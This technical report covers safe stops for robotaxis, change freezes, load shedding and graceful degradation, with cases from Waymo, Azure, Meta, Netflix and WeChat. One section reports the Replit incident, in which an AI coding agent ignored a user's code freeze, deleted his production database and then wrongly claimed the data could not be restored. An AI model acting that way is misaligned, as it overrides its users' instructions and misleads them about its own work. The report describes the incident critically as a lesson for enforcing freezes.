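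García and colleagues tested how long the slots in a refuge lane should be by having three drivers pull in ahead of a parked car, ten times each at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. The space needed rose from about 10 metres at the lowest speed to nearly 13 metres at the highest, so they recommend slots of at least 13 metres. The drivers were human and their cars had no faults, and the researchers warn that a car with serious sensor failures may need more room.

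Where the ramps are 250 metres apart, a safe harbour can fit an estimated 50 stalls on each side of its central lane. Tight ramp curves with a 50-metre radius take up 60 metres, and the stretches for slowing down and speeding up take another 45, leaving 145 metres for stalls. Each stall, angled at 60 degrees, takes up 2.9 metres of that length. Shorter distances between ramps and gentler curves quickly reduce the number of stalls.

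| Distance between ramps | Stalls with 50 m ramp curves | Stalls with 100 m ramp curves |
|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 12 | none |
| 150 m | 30 | 12 |
| 200 m | 64 | 46 |
| 250 m | 100 | 80 |

Nobody has yet tested these designs with real automated traffic or worked out how many stalls it would need. Many road standards also forbid extra access points along interchange ramps, which rules out some of the best sites.

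### What the rules require

European Union rules require a fully automated car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it can't continue. The car may leave the resulting minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Germany and Switzerland have more specific rules on how the operator approves the next manoeuvre. According to Kröger and Brettin, none of these rules specifies what to do if the cause remains or if the car has lost only part of its equipment.

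The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The rules also use a new term, "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because stopping a car usually reduces its risk without minimising it.

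AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by a vehicle-security company, describes two classes of driving system in the UN rules, one that relies on a human to take over and one that doesn't. In the first class, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the human is missing or fails to respond, which is a stricter requirement than SAE's for level 3. The drafters also worked on guidance about unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to the record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the risk of a crash, so a stopped car can meet it even if it is blocking an ambulance.

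The United States has no comparable system of federal approval. Kröger and Brettin describe its approach as voluntary self-assessment, in which manufacturers publish safety reports based on official guidance. The manufacturer therefore largely decides where a vehicle stops. A UN official says in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the United States was among the markets that endorsed the UN rules. That endorsement doesn't change US law by itself. States can set their own conditions, and in California robotaxi companies need permits from two agencies.

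### When a stopped car gets in the way

On a motorway, the main danger of stopping in a lane is that a fast vehicle will hit the car. Kröger and Brettin therefore suggest that a remote operator should check at once whether the car can still reach the shoulder. During that move, however, the connection may drop or the car may swerve into a faster lane, so the operator may find the risk unacceptable whether the car moves or stays. One remedy is to keep cars off roads where a minimal risk manoeuvre would probably leave them in an unacceptable position, but this would shrink the area they can serve.

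City traffic is slower, so a collision with a stationary car is less likely and less severe. The car does more of its harm by blocking the street for everyone who needs it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly documented cases from 2022 to 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road. In another, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance crew on its way there.

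Tandon and colleagues sort the cases by which part of the driving system fell short. Perception means recognising what is on the road, planning means choosing what to do, and control means carrying it out. A car that doesn't recognise a police officer's hand signals has a perception problem, and one that parks across a ramp in a storm has a planning problem. Most cases involve two of the three. Control appears in seven cases, planning in six and perception in five.

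These counts are weak evidence of which problem is most common on the road. Five of the 11 cases come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and the rest from local news reports and San Francisco city documents. Some entries describe a recurring pattern instead of one event, and one concerns a delivery robot. In at least two, the problem was that a car kept moving, either through an emergency scene or away from police. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that incident reporting is inconsistent and that their sample is small. The cases establish that stopping can cause serious obstruction, but not how often it does so or how many crashes it prevents.

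In the best-known failure of this kind, a car moved when it should have stayed where it was. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but here the car dragged her about 6 metres as it did so. Cruise at first didn't fully disclose what had happened. Regulators revoked its permit and the company eventually ceased operations, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* recounts.

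Tandon and colleagues want cars to respond better to the people around them, for example by obeying police gestures and spoken instructions. They cite a gesture-recognition system that was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. They also recommend using remote human assistance more. The largest robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco showed what can go wrong with remote assistance.

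### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote operator. The operator advises on the safest action without taking over the driving, and the car then normally continues.

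Waymo cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was new, and it had worked during smaller outages. The company doesn't report how many cars waited or for how long, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

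Such a system can back up suddenly. Tandon and colleagues mention a company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Suppose 70 operators serve 1,000 cars and each request takes one minute (the last two figures are invented for illustration). The operators can then answer at most 70 requests a minute.

| Average driving time between requests | Cars standing still at any moment | Average length of a stop |
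|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 48 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 300 | 4.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 650 | 9.3 minutes |

In the first case the operators have time to spare. In the second, each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes, so 700 moving cars are enough to keep all the operators busy, and the other 300 cars are stopped. Doubling the rate at which cars ask for help increases the number of stopped cars sixfold. The model leaves out the stopped cars' effect on traffic, which would probably make matters worse.

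How well the cars' hold worked therefore depended on the escalation channel. On an ordinary day, cars become uncertain mostly independently of one another, so a fairly small team can answer them all. The blackout made many cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time. A design that relies on separate faults fails under these conditions, as it does when a common cause disables several sensors at once. Approval queues for AI agents could back up in the same way.

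Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, and several experts told Axios they suspected that cars had lost contact with the operators. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the cars may have rejected the operators' advice, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have handled the overload badly. Images also showed robotaxis blocking one another, so operators might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the software treats each car separately.

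Smith also questions whether these cars were behaving as level 4 vehicles. Under the ISO standard, a temporary stop within the operational design domain is part of normal driving, so a car waiting for an answer at a dark signal hasn't necessarily started an MRM. The wait may last a few seconds or many minutes. If the car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith considers level 3 the more appropriate label, because the car depends on a human to get it to an acceptable place. The cars were in effect holding, but nobody had designed the wait as a holding state or set a time limit after which they would park.

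Waymo then imposed a better hold on the whole fleet. It suspended the service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that the cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and had asked him or her to remove the cars immediately. Tow-truck operators said they spent hours removing cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

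Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident a "shot across the bow". In a Reuters report republished by Insurance Journal, he argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said the blackout was not an exotic case, since California often loses power. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and to require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both want companies to have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. That seems sensible, because a confirmation step that works for 50 cars can fail for 1,000 even if no individual car has become less safe.

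Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for confirmation. It began giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Fewer requests shorten the queue, but they also give operators fewer chances to catch mistakes. The change is a clear improvement if operators hardly ever overruled the cars at dark signals, but Waymo hasn't said how often they did. Software tuned for power outages may not help much in other emergencies, whereas spare operators, or a rule that a car parks after waiting too long, would help in many of them.

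### Gridlock and floods in 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away. A car with a flat battery can stay safely braked but can't drive out of the way, so even a stationary car can wait only for a limited time before it loses the ability to move.

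The next suspension came on 18 November 2026, when Waymo paused its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents based on press reports, puts the pause at around 11 a.m. One car had blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, but some cars were still on the road when the streets flooded. The 2019 industry paper recommends stopping in the path of travel when the road is flooded, among other conditions, so a car may have no better option by the time it reaches the water.

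Five days later, Waymo suspended the service before the next storm arrived. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November, with heavy rain and exceptionally high tides forecast. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. With the cars already off the road, none would have to find a stopping place on a flooded street or wait for an operator's answer. If the storm had turned out mild, the pause would have been equivalent to a spurious trip, but the consequences would have been fairly minor: Waymo would have lost some fares, and passengers would have had to find another ride.

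## Freezing deployments, configuration and automation during an incident

Software operators can use a change freeze to temporarily stop deployments, configuration changes or automated adjustments while the service keeps running. This is similar to Waymo's pause before the November storm, which stopped the whole fleet before anyone knew which car would get into trouble. The operator of the online shop used a small freeze when she stopped the new release from spreading to more servers. She could also have frozen the shop's settings, its traffic routing, or the programs that add servers when load rises.

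### Four things to freeze

| What stops | What the freeze prevents | Who usually orders it | How to enforce it | What keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code releases | A suspect version reaches more servers, or further suspects join it | The engineer on call, or an automatic health check | The deployment tool refuses to start or continue a rollout | Settings, data, traffic |
| Configuration | New settings reach every server, often within minutes | The team that runs the configuration system, or the system itself | The system rejects new settings or stops sending them out | Code, data, the age of security certificates |
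| Traffic routing | Requests move to another version or region | The person coordinating the response, or the network team | Fixed traffic shares, with automatic failover switched off | The number of requests, the health of the servers |
| Automated controllers | Programs add, remove or restart servers | The team that runs the controller | A pause switch, or fixed upper and lower limits | Load, hardware faults, other controllers |

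Some release freezes start automatically. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a health checker that can compare servers that have received a change with servers that haven't. If the changed servers look worse, most of Meta's deployment systems roll the change back, while others pause and page an engineer. A pause leaves some servers on the new version and the rest on the old one, which may cause other problems.

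Pinning traffic means keeping its current routing fixed. If the shop sends 10% of its customers to the new version, pinning keeps that share constant, so the team can compare error rates between the two versions. Pinning traffic to a region stops requests from moving to a second region that may not have capacity for them. But if the pinned region fails, its customers won't be moved elsewhere.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) includes a good case for stopping a controller. On 29 September 2026, a surge of requests in a Swedish region used up the network connections of a service that Microsoft's AI products rely on. An automatic health check restarted any server that couldn't reach its database, leaving fewer servers to handle the load. Engineers tried adding servers and computing resources, with little success. More than five hours into the outage, they removed the health check's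 dependence on the database connection. The restarts stopped and service recovered within 18 minutes. The engineers traced the surge to a deployment from that morning only after service had recovered. They have kept the new health check as a repair.

### How many outages begin with a change

When nobody knows the cause of an incident, a freeze keeps a bad change from spreading and makes the system easier to diagnose. If 20 more changes go out during the next hour, the team has 20 more possible causes to consider and can't easily tell whether an improvement came from its own fix.

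The size of the first benefit depends on how many outages begin with a change, and the figures are poor. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) repeats a widely quoted Google estimate of roughly 70%, without a date or method. Sillito and Kutomi's 2020 study has a known method but a small sample. Of its 30 incidents, ten began with a deployment and three with infrastructure changes or routine maintenance, a total of 43%. Meta (2025) reports that code changes cause more of its serious incidents than any other category and that configuration changes are another large group, but it gives no percentages. A reasonable working guess is that about half of outages begin with a change.

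The chance that any one change causes an incident is much lower. Kapel and colleagues examined 175,000 changes made at the bank ING between November 2022 and October 2023, and found that about 2.4% caused a high-priority incident. The true share may be higher, because the count depends on staff naming the responsible change in the incident record. Still, a freeze on all changes at such a company would mostly stop harmless ones.

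A freeze also can't remove a weakness that is already in the system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, describes He and colleagues' study of 256 incidents, in which about 38% of the faulty changes had made the system less able to tolerate later faults. Such a fault may come long after the change, so engineers who look only at the last few hours may miss the cause.

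### The Azure Front Door outage

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic at more than 200 locations, called edge sites, and passes it to its customers' servers. It failed worldwide on 29 October 2025. Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's review, which gives this timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October, 15:35 | Valid customer changes produce faulty internal data |
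| 15:39 | The data has reached most edge sites |
| 15:41 | Servers start to crash and customers lose connections |
| 15:43 | A protection system automatically blocks all new and unfinished configuration changes |
| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts engineers, who begin to investigate |
| 17:10 | Engineers start removing the faulty settings from the last known good configuration |
| 17:30 | Engineers block all customer changes from reaching the servers |
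| 17:40 | Deployment of the corrected configuration begins |
| 18:30 | Customers start to see improvement |
| 30 October, 00:05 | Service is back to normal, but the freeze continues |
| 2 November | Microsoft starts working through the queue of customer changes |
| 5 November | The freeze ends |

The customer had made the changes across two versions of the control-plane software, and the combination produced data that the servers couldn't handle. Microsoft's protection system sends out new settings in stages and checks the servers' health after each stage. At the time it waited only about a minute between stages, but the servers crashed about five minutes after receiving the data, so every check passed.

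The automatic freeze began only two minutes after the first crashes, but the faulty data was already at most edge sites. The freeze could keep the situation from getting more complicated but couldn't reverse it. The system had also saved the faulty data in its last known good configuration, because the rollout had looked healthy. Microsoft edited the latest copy by hand rather than return to an older one, citing the stability of the system. Its engineers then had to send out their own configuration change while customers' changes stayed blocked, so a freeze without an exception for the repair would have prolonged the outage.

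The outage lasted 8 hours and 24 minutes, but customers couldn't change their settings for about a week. According to the notices collected in IsDown's *Information* (2025), they couldn't create, update or delete settings, or purge old copies of their pages from Microsoft's servers. In *Azure Migration from CDN Classic Purge issue*, a question on a Microsoft support forum, Pereira (2025) describes updating some applications just before the outage and being unable the next day to purge the old copies or move to another set-up. Customers who supply their own security certificates could renew them again from about 4 November, a day before the other restrictions ended.

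During the outage, Microsoft advised customers to consider getting around the block by using a separate routing service to send visitors straight to their own servers, according to Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025). That would have restored access for some sites, but not every customer had such a route ready. Microsoft's review doesn't estimate how many changes the freeze blocked or what customers lost, so the total harm is unknown.

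*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's later account, calls the week-long freeze a difficult decision that let the company install safeguards faster. The decision seems defensible, because reopening the system on 30 October would have risked a second worldwide outage if another valid customer change triggered the same bug. During the freeze, Microsoft fixed the defects, made its servers finish processing new settings before a rollout could advance, and added stages with longer waits. These safeguards made customers' changes slower after the freeze. Changes that used to reach all sites in 5 to 10 minutes now took about 45, though later guidance from Microsoft gives a figure of up to 20.

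### When the freeze does the damage

The Front Door freeze also stopped customers from changing their firewall rules, so a customer who came under attack that week couldn't have blocked the attacker with a new rule at Front Door. A freeze on software updates creates the same problem when a security patch is waiting, and the risk grows each day the freeze lasts.

Freezing a controller is dangerous when the controller has been compensating for the fault. Suppose the shop's autoscaler, which adds and removes servers to match demand, is running 20 servers at 60% capacity. If the operator freezes it overnight and traffic doubles in the morning, demand will reach 120% of capacity and at least one request in six will fail. A safer freeze would stop the autoscaler from removing servers but still let it add them, unless extra servers would overload the database. AWS accepted a much longer loss of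 automation when it disabled the DNS automation for its DynamoDB database service worldwide after an outage in October 2025.

The end of a freeze can also cause an outage. Microsoft had temporarily restricted operating-system updates for a group of network gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to Azure. When the restriction expired in September 2026, many updates resumed within a short period. The gateways restarted and requested their settings from a control plane that an earlier change had slowed. It couldn't keep up, and customers in more than 30 regions had trouble managing their networks. Some lost connections.

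Microsoft paused the updates 75 minutes after the trouble began, but the pause didn't end the outage. Shifting traffic helped only briefly, so engineers stopped that too. The outage ended after 5 hours and 45 minutes, once they had rolled back the change that slowed the control plane. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

Even without such a surge, a large batch is more likely to contain a fault, and the fault is harder to trace. If each change has a 2.4% chance of causing a serious incident, as at ING, and the risks are independent, a batch of 10 has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad change, and a batch of 50 has a 70% chance. The expected number of bad changes is the same as if they had gone out one at a time, but when something breaks, the team has to look for the cause among 50 changes instead of one.

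False alarms can cause the same kind of queue. KL and colleagues report that needless pauses and rollbacks at Meta delayed later deployments and left more services partly updated. Engineers also stopped investigating checks that were often wrong, much as plant operators lose confidence in a safety function that keeps tripping. Over one year, Meta cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers test a proposed check against 30 days of past data.

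The queue of changes held back by a freeze may also grow faster as AI tools speed up programming. Google Cloud (2025) surveyed software teams and found that AI adoption is associated with less stable software delivery. It argues that a greater volume of changes causes instability where testing and other controls are weak. The survey didn't measure freezes, but a team that writes more code per day will have more of it waiting after a week's freeze.

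### What calendar freezes can tell us

The best measurements come from calendar freezes, which companies plan in advance for busy periods or holidays. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, online retailers want reliable systems around Black Friday, and most companies have fewer people available to fix problems between Christmas and New Year. A calendar freeze starts with a working system, has a known end date, and leaves time to prepare. *Moving Fast and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, 2024) reports that running deployments at Meta had to finish before the freeze began. An incident freeze may begin partway through a deployment and has to last until the team understands enough to lift it.

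Meta used to block all code changes during its most sensitive periods, then moved to blocking only risky ones. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) used past data to test ways of identifying risky changes. Expert-written lists of important files would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. A statistical model that stopped the same share of changes would have caught 60.8%. Two of the model's strongest warning signs were that a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage and that it altered many lines of code.

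In the winter freeze of 2023, the model held up 16% of changes, and engineers got about a third of those through by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. This is encouraging, but the comparison has no control group, and other improvements at Meta may have contributed. It also compares two kinds of freeze, so we can't use it to work out how many outages either one prevented compared with no freeze.

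These results apply only partly to incidents. Letting low-risk changes through makes sense when the system is healthy and the aim is to avoid a new fault. During an incident, even harmless changes make it harder to work out what is happening, so a short freeze on nearly everything may be better, with an exception for the repair.

### The Replit incident

A freeze also has to bind whoever can make changes, including AI agents. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 18 July, he wrote on X that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" and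 had then deleted his production database (post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*). Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. The Stack reports that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that also covered database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back, as the software engineer Vanlightly recounts. Tom's Hardware repeats the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of its past actions is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion itself is better established, since Replit's chief executive apologised and the company began separating databases.

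Lemkin's "code and action freeze" was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the production database. A block on deployments wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because deleting data isn't a deployment. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to change production data or give it a separate copy to work on.

People also bypass freezes that software enforces. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the worldwide Front Door outage, Microsoft engineers bypassed a protection system that had correctly stopped a different piece of faulty configuration data from spreading. They were cleaning up the stuck data by hand, as Tiwari and colleagues explain. The data reached more edge sites and crashed some of them, affecting availability mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%). Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures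 so that manual clean-ups must pass through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

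## Shedding load, switching off features and serving stale data

A change freeze doesn't reduce the work arriving at a system. When that work exceeds capacity, an operator can turn some requests away (load shedding) or keep answering with fewer features, lower quality or older data (graceful degradation). The operator of the online shop chose degradation when she switched off product recommendations to reduce the load on the database.

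### Why overload is worse than refusal

Suppose one of the shop's servers can complete 100 requests a second, and customers give up on a page after 2 seconds. Normally 90 requests a second arrive, but a promotion raises that to 120. The queue grows by 20 requests every second. After 10 seconds it holds 200 requests, so a new one waits 2 seconds. From about the twelfth second, the server still completes 100 requests a second, but all of them are for customers who have already left.

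If the promotion ends after a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting. With 90 new ones arriving each second, the queue shrinks by 10 a second, so the wait takes another 100 seconds to fall back to 2 seconds. That assumes nobody reloads the page. If the server had immediately refused 20 of every 120 requests, it could have answered the other 100 promptly throughout and returned to normal as soon as the promotion ended.

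Engineers describe this collapse by distinguishing throughput from goodput. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* defines throughput as all the requests sent to a server each second, and goodput as those it answers correctly and soon enough to be useful. Yanacek advises Amazon's teams to discard requests that have waited too long and, where possible, to serve the newest first. Real servers do worse than the one in the example because they also slow down as they handle more work at once.

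Mendiratta and Fedorka's *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix* describes a group of servers that could answer 130 requests a second while refusing another 120. Above 250 requests a second, the number of successful answers fell gradually. Without load shedding, an overloaded system went from full service to none and stayed down even after traffic had dropped to a level it could normally handle. If the group usually receives 100 requests a second, it can withstand a surge to two and a half times that level, although it will refuse nearly half of the requests at the peak.

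### Choosing which requests to refuse

Load shedding starts with a signal that a server is overloaded. Requests per second is a poor signal because, as Google's *Handling Overload* points out, different requests can need vastly different resources. The problem is probably worse for services that run language models, since much of the computation depends on the length of the answer, which isn't known in advance. Capping the length at least puts an upper bound on that computation.

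Limiting concurrency, the number of requests or connections open at once, is also hard to get right. Yanacek's team tried to find a good default for the maximum number of connections. When the limit was too low, the system turned customers away despite having spare capacity, and when it was too high, the servers became slow. A limit that suited one workload stopped working when the workload changed.

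A server with high processor (CPU) use isn't overloaded if it still answers on time. In *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) prefer to detect overload by queue delay, the time between a request's arrival and the start of work on it. Queue delay rises only when the server itself is short of capacity, whereas total response time can also rise because another service is slow. In their tests, a system that used response time began refusing requests at 630 a second, although the servers could handle about 750.

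The next step is to rank the requests. About half of Netflix's playback requests are prefetches, which load data for titles that a viewer may be about to choose. If a prefetch fails, the film starts a little later. When Netflix overloaded a server and refused requests at random, prefetches and viewers' attempts to play something failed equally often. When it refused prefetches first, every attempt to play something succeeded, though a large enough surge would have affected those too. Yanacek adds that requests that finish a task should come before those that start one. In the shop, a customer who is paying should take priority over one opening the home page.

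A system should refuse a request as early as possible, because any work already done on it is wasted. Netflix puts the priority in a short label at the front of each request, so a small program beside the application can refuse the request without reading the rest. In one test, a server received up to six times as many requests as it could serve, and the ones it accepted were no slower than usual. Refusing a request still takes some work, and Yanacek warns that a forgotten logging statement can add far more. Refusing requests before they reach the server takes the least work, but engineers then know less about whom they turned away. Amazon therefore sheds load at several layers.

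Netflix originally shed load only at the gateway where outside requests enter its systems. According to InfoQ (2025), it has since moved the decision about what to shed to individual services. The gateway could detect trouble in a service only after errors had begun, and it never handled the internal batch jobs that produced much of the low-priority work.

Load shedding can also interfere with an autoscaler. If both respond to the same level of CPU use, shedding may keep CPU use just below the level at which the autoscaler would add servers. In Netflix's example settings, the autoscaler aims for 50% CPU use, and the servers start refusing non-critical requests at 60% and critical ones at 80%. Netflix found such thresholds too laborious to tune by hand for hundreds of services, so it now generates them from past traffic and tests them before use. *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed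 Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2023) describes a load-shedding program trained on old logs, which reacted faster than hand-written rules in a Java computing service.

### Load shedding at WeChat

WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, ran on more than 3,000 services and 20,000 machines in 2018. Traffic at peak hours was about three times the daily average, and at Lunar New Year it could reach ten times. Zhou and colleagues describe DAGOR, the system that sheds load across all these services.

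DAGOR deals with a problem that random refusal makes worse. If a task needs two successful calls to an overloaded service that refuses half of all calls at random, only a quarter of the tasks succeed. When the service can handle 100 calls a second and 100 tasks arrive, 25 succeed, although there is enough capacity for 50. The rest of the capacity goes to tasks that fail halfway.

To avoid this, DAGOR gives every request two priorities when it enters the system, and every further call made on its behalf inherits them. The business priority depends on what the user is doing. Logging in ranks highest, because nothing else works without it, and payments rank above messages. According to WeChat's records, a payments outage draws 100 times as many complaints as a similar messaging outage. The user priority is one of 128 levels, which DAGOR calculates from the user's ID with a formula that changes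 every hour. During that hour, a request that gets through its first call will very probably get through its second. The hourly change keeps the same users from always having their requests rejected.

Each server checks its average queue delay every second or every 2,000 requests, whichever comes first. A delay above 20 milliseconds counts as overload. The server then sets a target for the next period:

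- after an overload, target = 0.95 × requests admitted;
- otherwise, target = requests admitted + 0.01 × requests received.

If 1,000 requests arrived and the server admitted 800, it aims to admit 760 next if it was overloaded and 810 if it was not. It uses a count of recent requests at each priority level to set the cut-off that meets this target. At 5% a step, a server that admits twice as much as it can handle needs about 14 steps, or at most 14 seconds, to halve its load. It also includes the current cut-off in its replies, so the services that call it can avoid sending requests it would reject.

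In a test on three servers, DAGOR did about as well as two older methods, CoDel and SEDA, when each task needed one call. With two calls per task, its success rate was about 50% higher than theirs, and its lead grew with three and four calls. Its success rate stayed close to the theoretical maximum throughout. The tests used artificial traffic on a small cluster. DAGOR had run in production for five years by then, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many outages it prevented.

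An earlier WeChat design based the second priority on the login session instead of the user. People who met an error often logged out and back in, which added to the load. The new session might have a better priority, so they had a reason to keep doing it. WeChat also used to let developers adjust priorities for their own services, but withdrew the option because it was error-prone and hard to manage across teams. Actions missing from the central list now get the lowest priority.

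Netflix lets a service lower a request's priority but never raise it. Engineers also test the priority labels by deliberately making requests fail, which should noticeably affect viewers only when the request is high-priority. These tests showed that some supposedly important requests had adequate substitutes, while other requests were unintentionally critical.

The most serious objection to refusing requests is that the software sending them will try again. Even one round of retries can double the traffic to a struggling service. Netflix limits retries to a share of first attempts and cuts off low-priority retries first. This limit works only on software that Netflix controls, so a service that sheds load still needs enough spare capacity to refuse the retries that reach it.

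### Brownout and the dimmer

A page without recommendations is more useful to the user than a refused request. *Brownout* (Klein, Maggio and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way for a program to leave out optional content automatically instead of refusing requests. The name comes from electricity grids, where operators may lower the voltage to prevent a blackout.

Developers first mark part of a page as optional. A number between 0 and 1 called the dimmer, written Θ, then sets the probability that the server includes this part for any given request. At Θ = 0.7, about 70% of pages come with recommendations. A controller measures the response time at regular intervals and adjusts the dimmer:

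Θ<sub>k+1</sub> = Θ<sub>k</sub> + ((1 − p) / α) × e<sub>k+1</sub>

Here e is the target response time minus the measured one, and α is an estimate of how strongly the dimmer affects response time. In its simplest form, α is the latest response time divided by the latest dimmer value. The designer chooses p, between 0 and 1, to set how cautious the controller is.

Suppose the target is 1 second, the measured time is 1.4 seconds and the dimmer is at 0.7. Then e is −0.4 and α is 1.4 / 0.7 = 2. The dimmer falls to 0.6 with p = 0.5, but only to 0.68 with p = 0.9. A higher p makes the controller react more slowly but keeps it stable with a less accurate estimate of α. In this model, the controller remains stable as long as the true α is less than 2 / (1 − p) times the estimate, which is 4 times at p = 0.5 and 20 times at p = 0.9.

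The formula does not include the cause of the delay, so the controller responds the same way to a crowd of visitors, a failed machine or a neighbouring program using up the processor. Brownout can therefore begin before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

Klein and colleagues tested it on RUBiS, a mock auction site to which they had added recommendations. To serve a fixed number of users, the site needed four processor cores with recommendations on every page and a fifth of one core with none. The controlled version needed two-fifths of a core and restored recommendations whenever it had spare capacity.

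In another experiment, they repeatedly varied the processing power between four cores and half a core. A version that always put recommendations on half of its pages had delays of up to 10 seconds and took a minute to catch up after capacity returned. The controlled version with p = 0.5 recovered from each cut in under 20 seconds. Over ten patterns of changing capacity, the best controller would have earned more than any of nine fixed settings, assuming that recommendations raise the value of a page by 50%. Klein and colleagues based that assumption on a study of song sales. All the tests ran on a single physical machine.

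*Event-Driven Application Brownout* (Desmeurs, Klein and colleagues, 2015) reports that an improved controller was 11 times better than competing methods at keeping response times near the target on heavily used servers. But no controller can help once the dimmer has reached zero. If the essential part of the page still overloads the servers, they have to start refusing requests.

### Switching off features at Meta

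At Meta, people decide whether to switch off features. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of switches, called knobs, in the code of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. One knob makes Facebook list comments in chronological order instead of ranking them with a model. Product teams propose the knobs, measure how much computing each one saves and how users react, and then assign each knob to a level.

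| Level | Intended use | Target saving in the product's computing demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Normal operation, with every feature on | None |
| 3 | Fairly small surges, such as New Year's Eve | 5% |
| 2 | Loss of a whole data-centre region | 10% |
| 1 | Rare emergencies, such as a global outage | 20% |

On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge in demand for Facebook began at about 5 a.m. Pacific time and coincided with the daily peak. At 6:35, with the servers close to overload, operators switched to Defcon level 3. Demand kept rising, so they moved to level 2 at about 7:15. They turned everything back on at around 8:00, having avoided an outage. Meza and colleagues say that Defcon prevented "many dozens" of similar overloads in its first three years, though nobody can be sure how many would have become outages without it.

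People had time to decide that morning because the surge built up over more than an hour. The shop's server in the earlier example lost all its useful output in 12 seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. A service that may face both kinds of surge needs automatic load shedding for the first seconds and can leave the larger choices about features to an operator.

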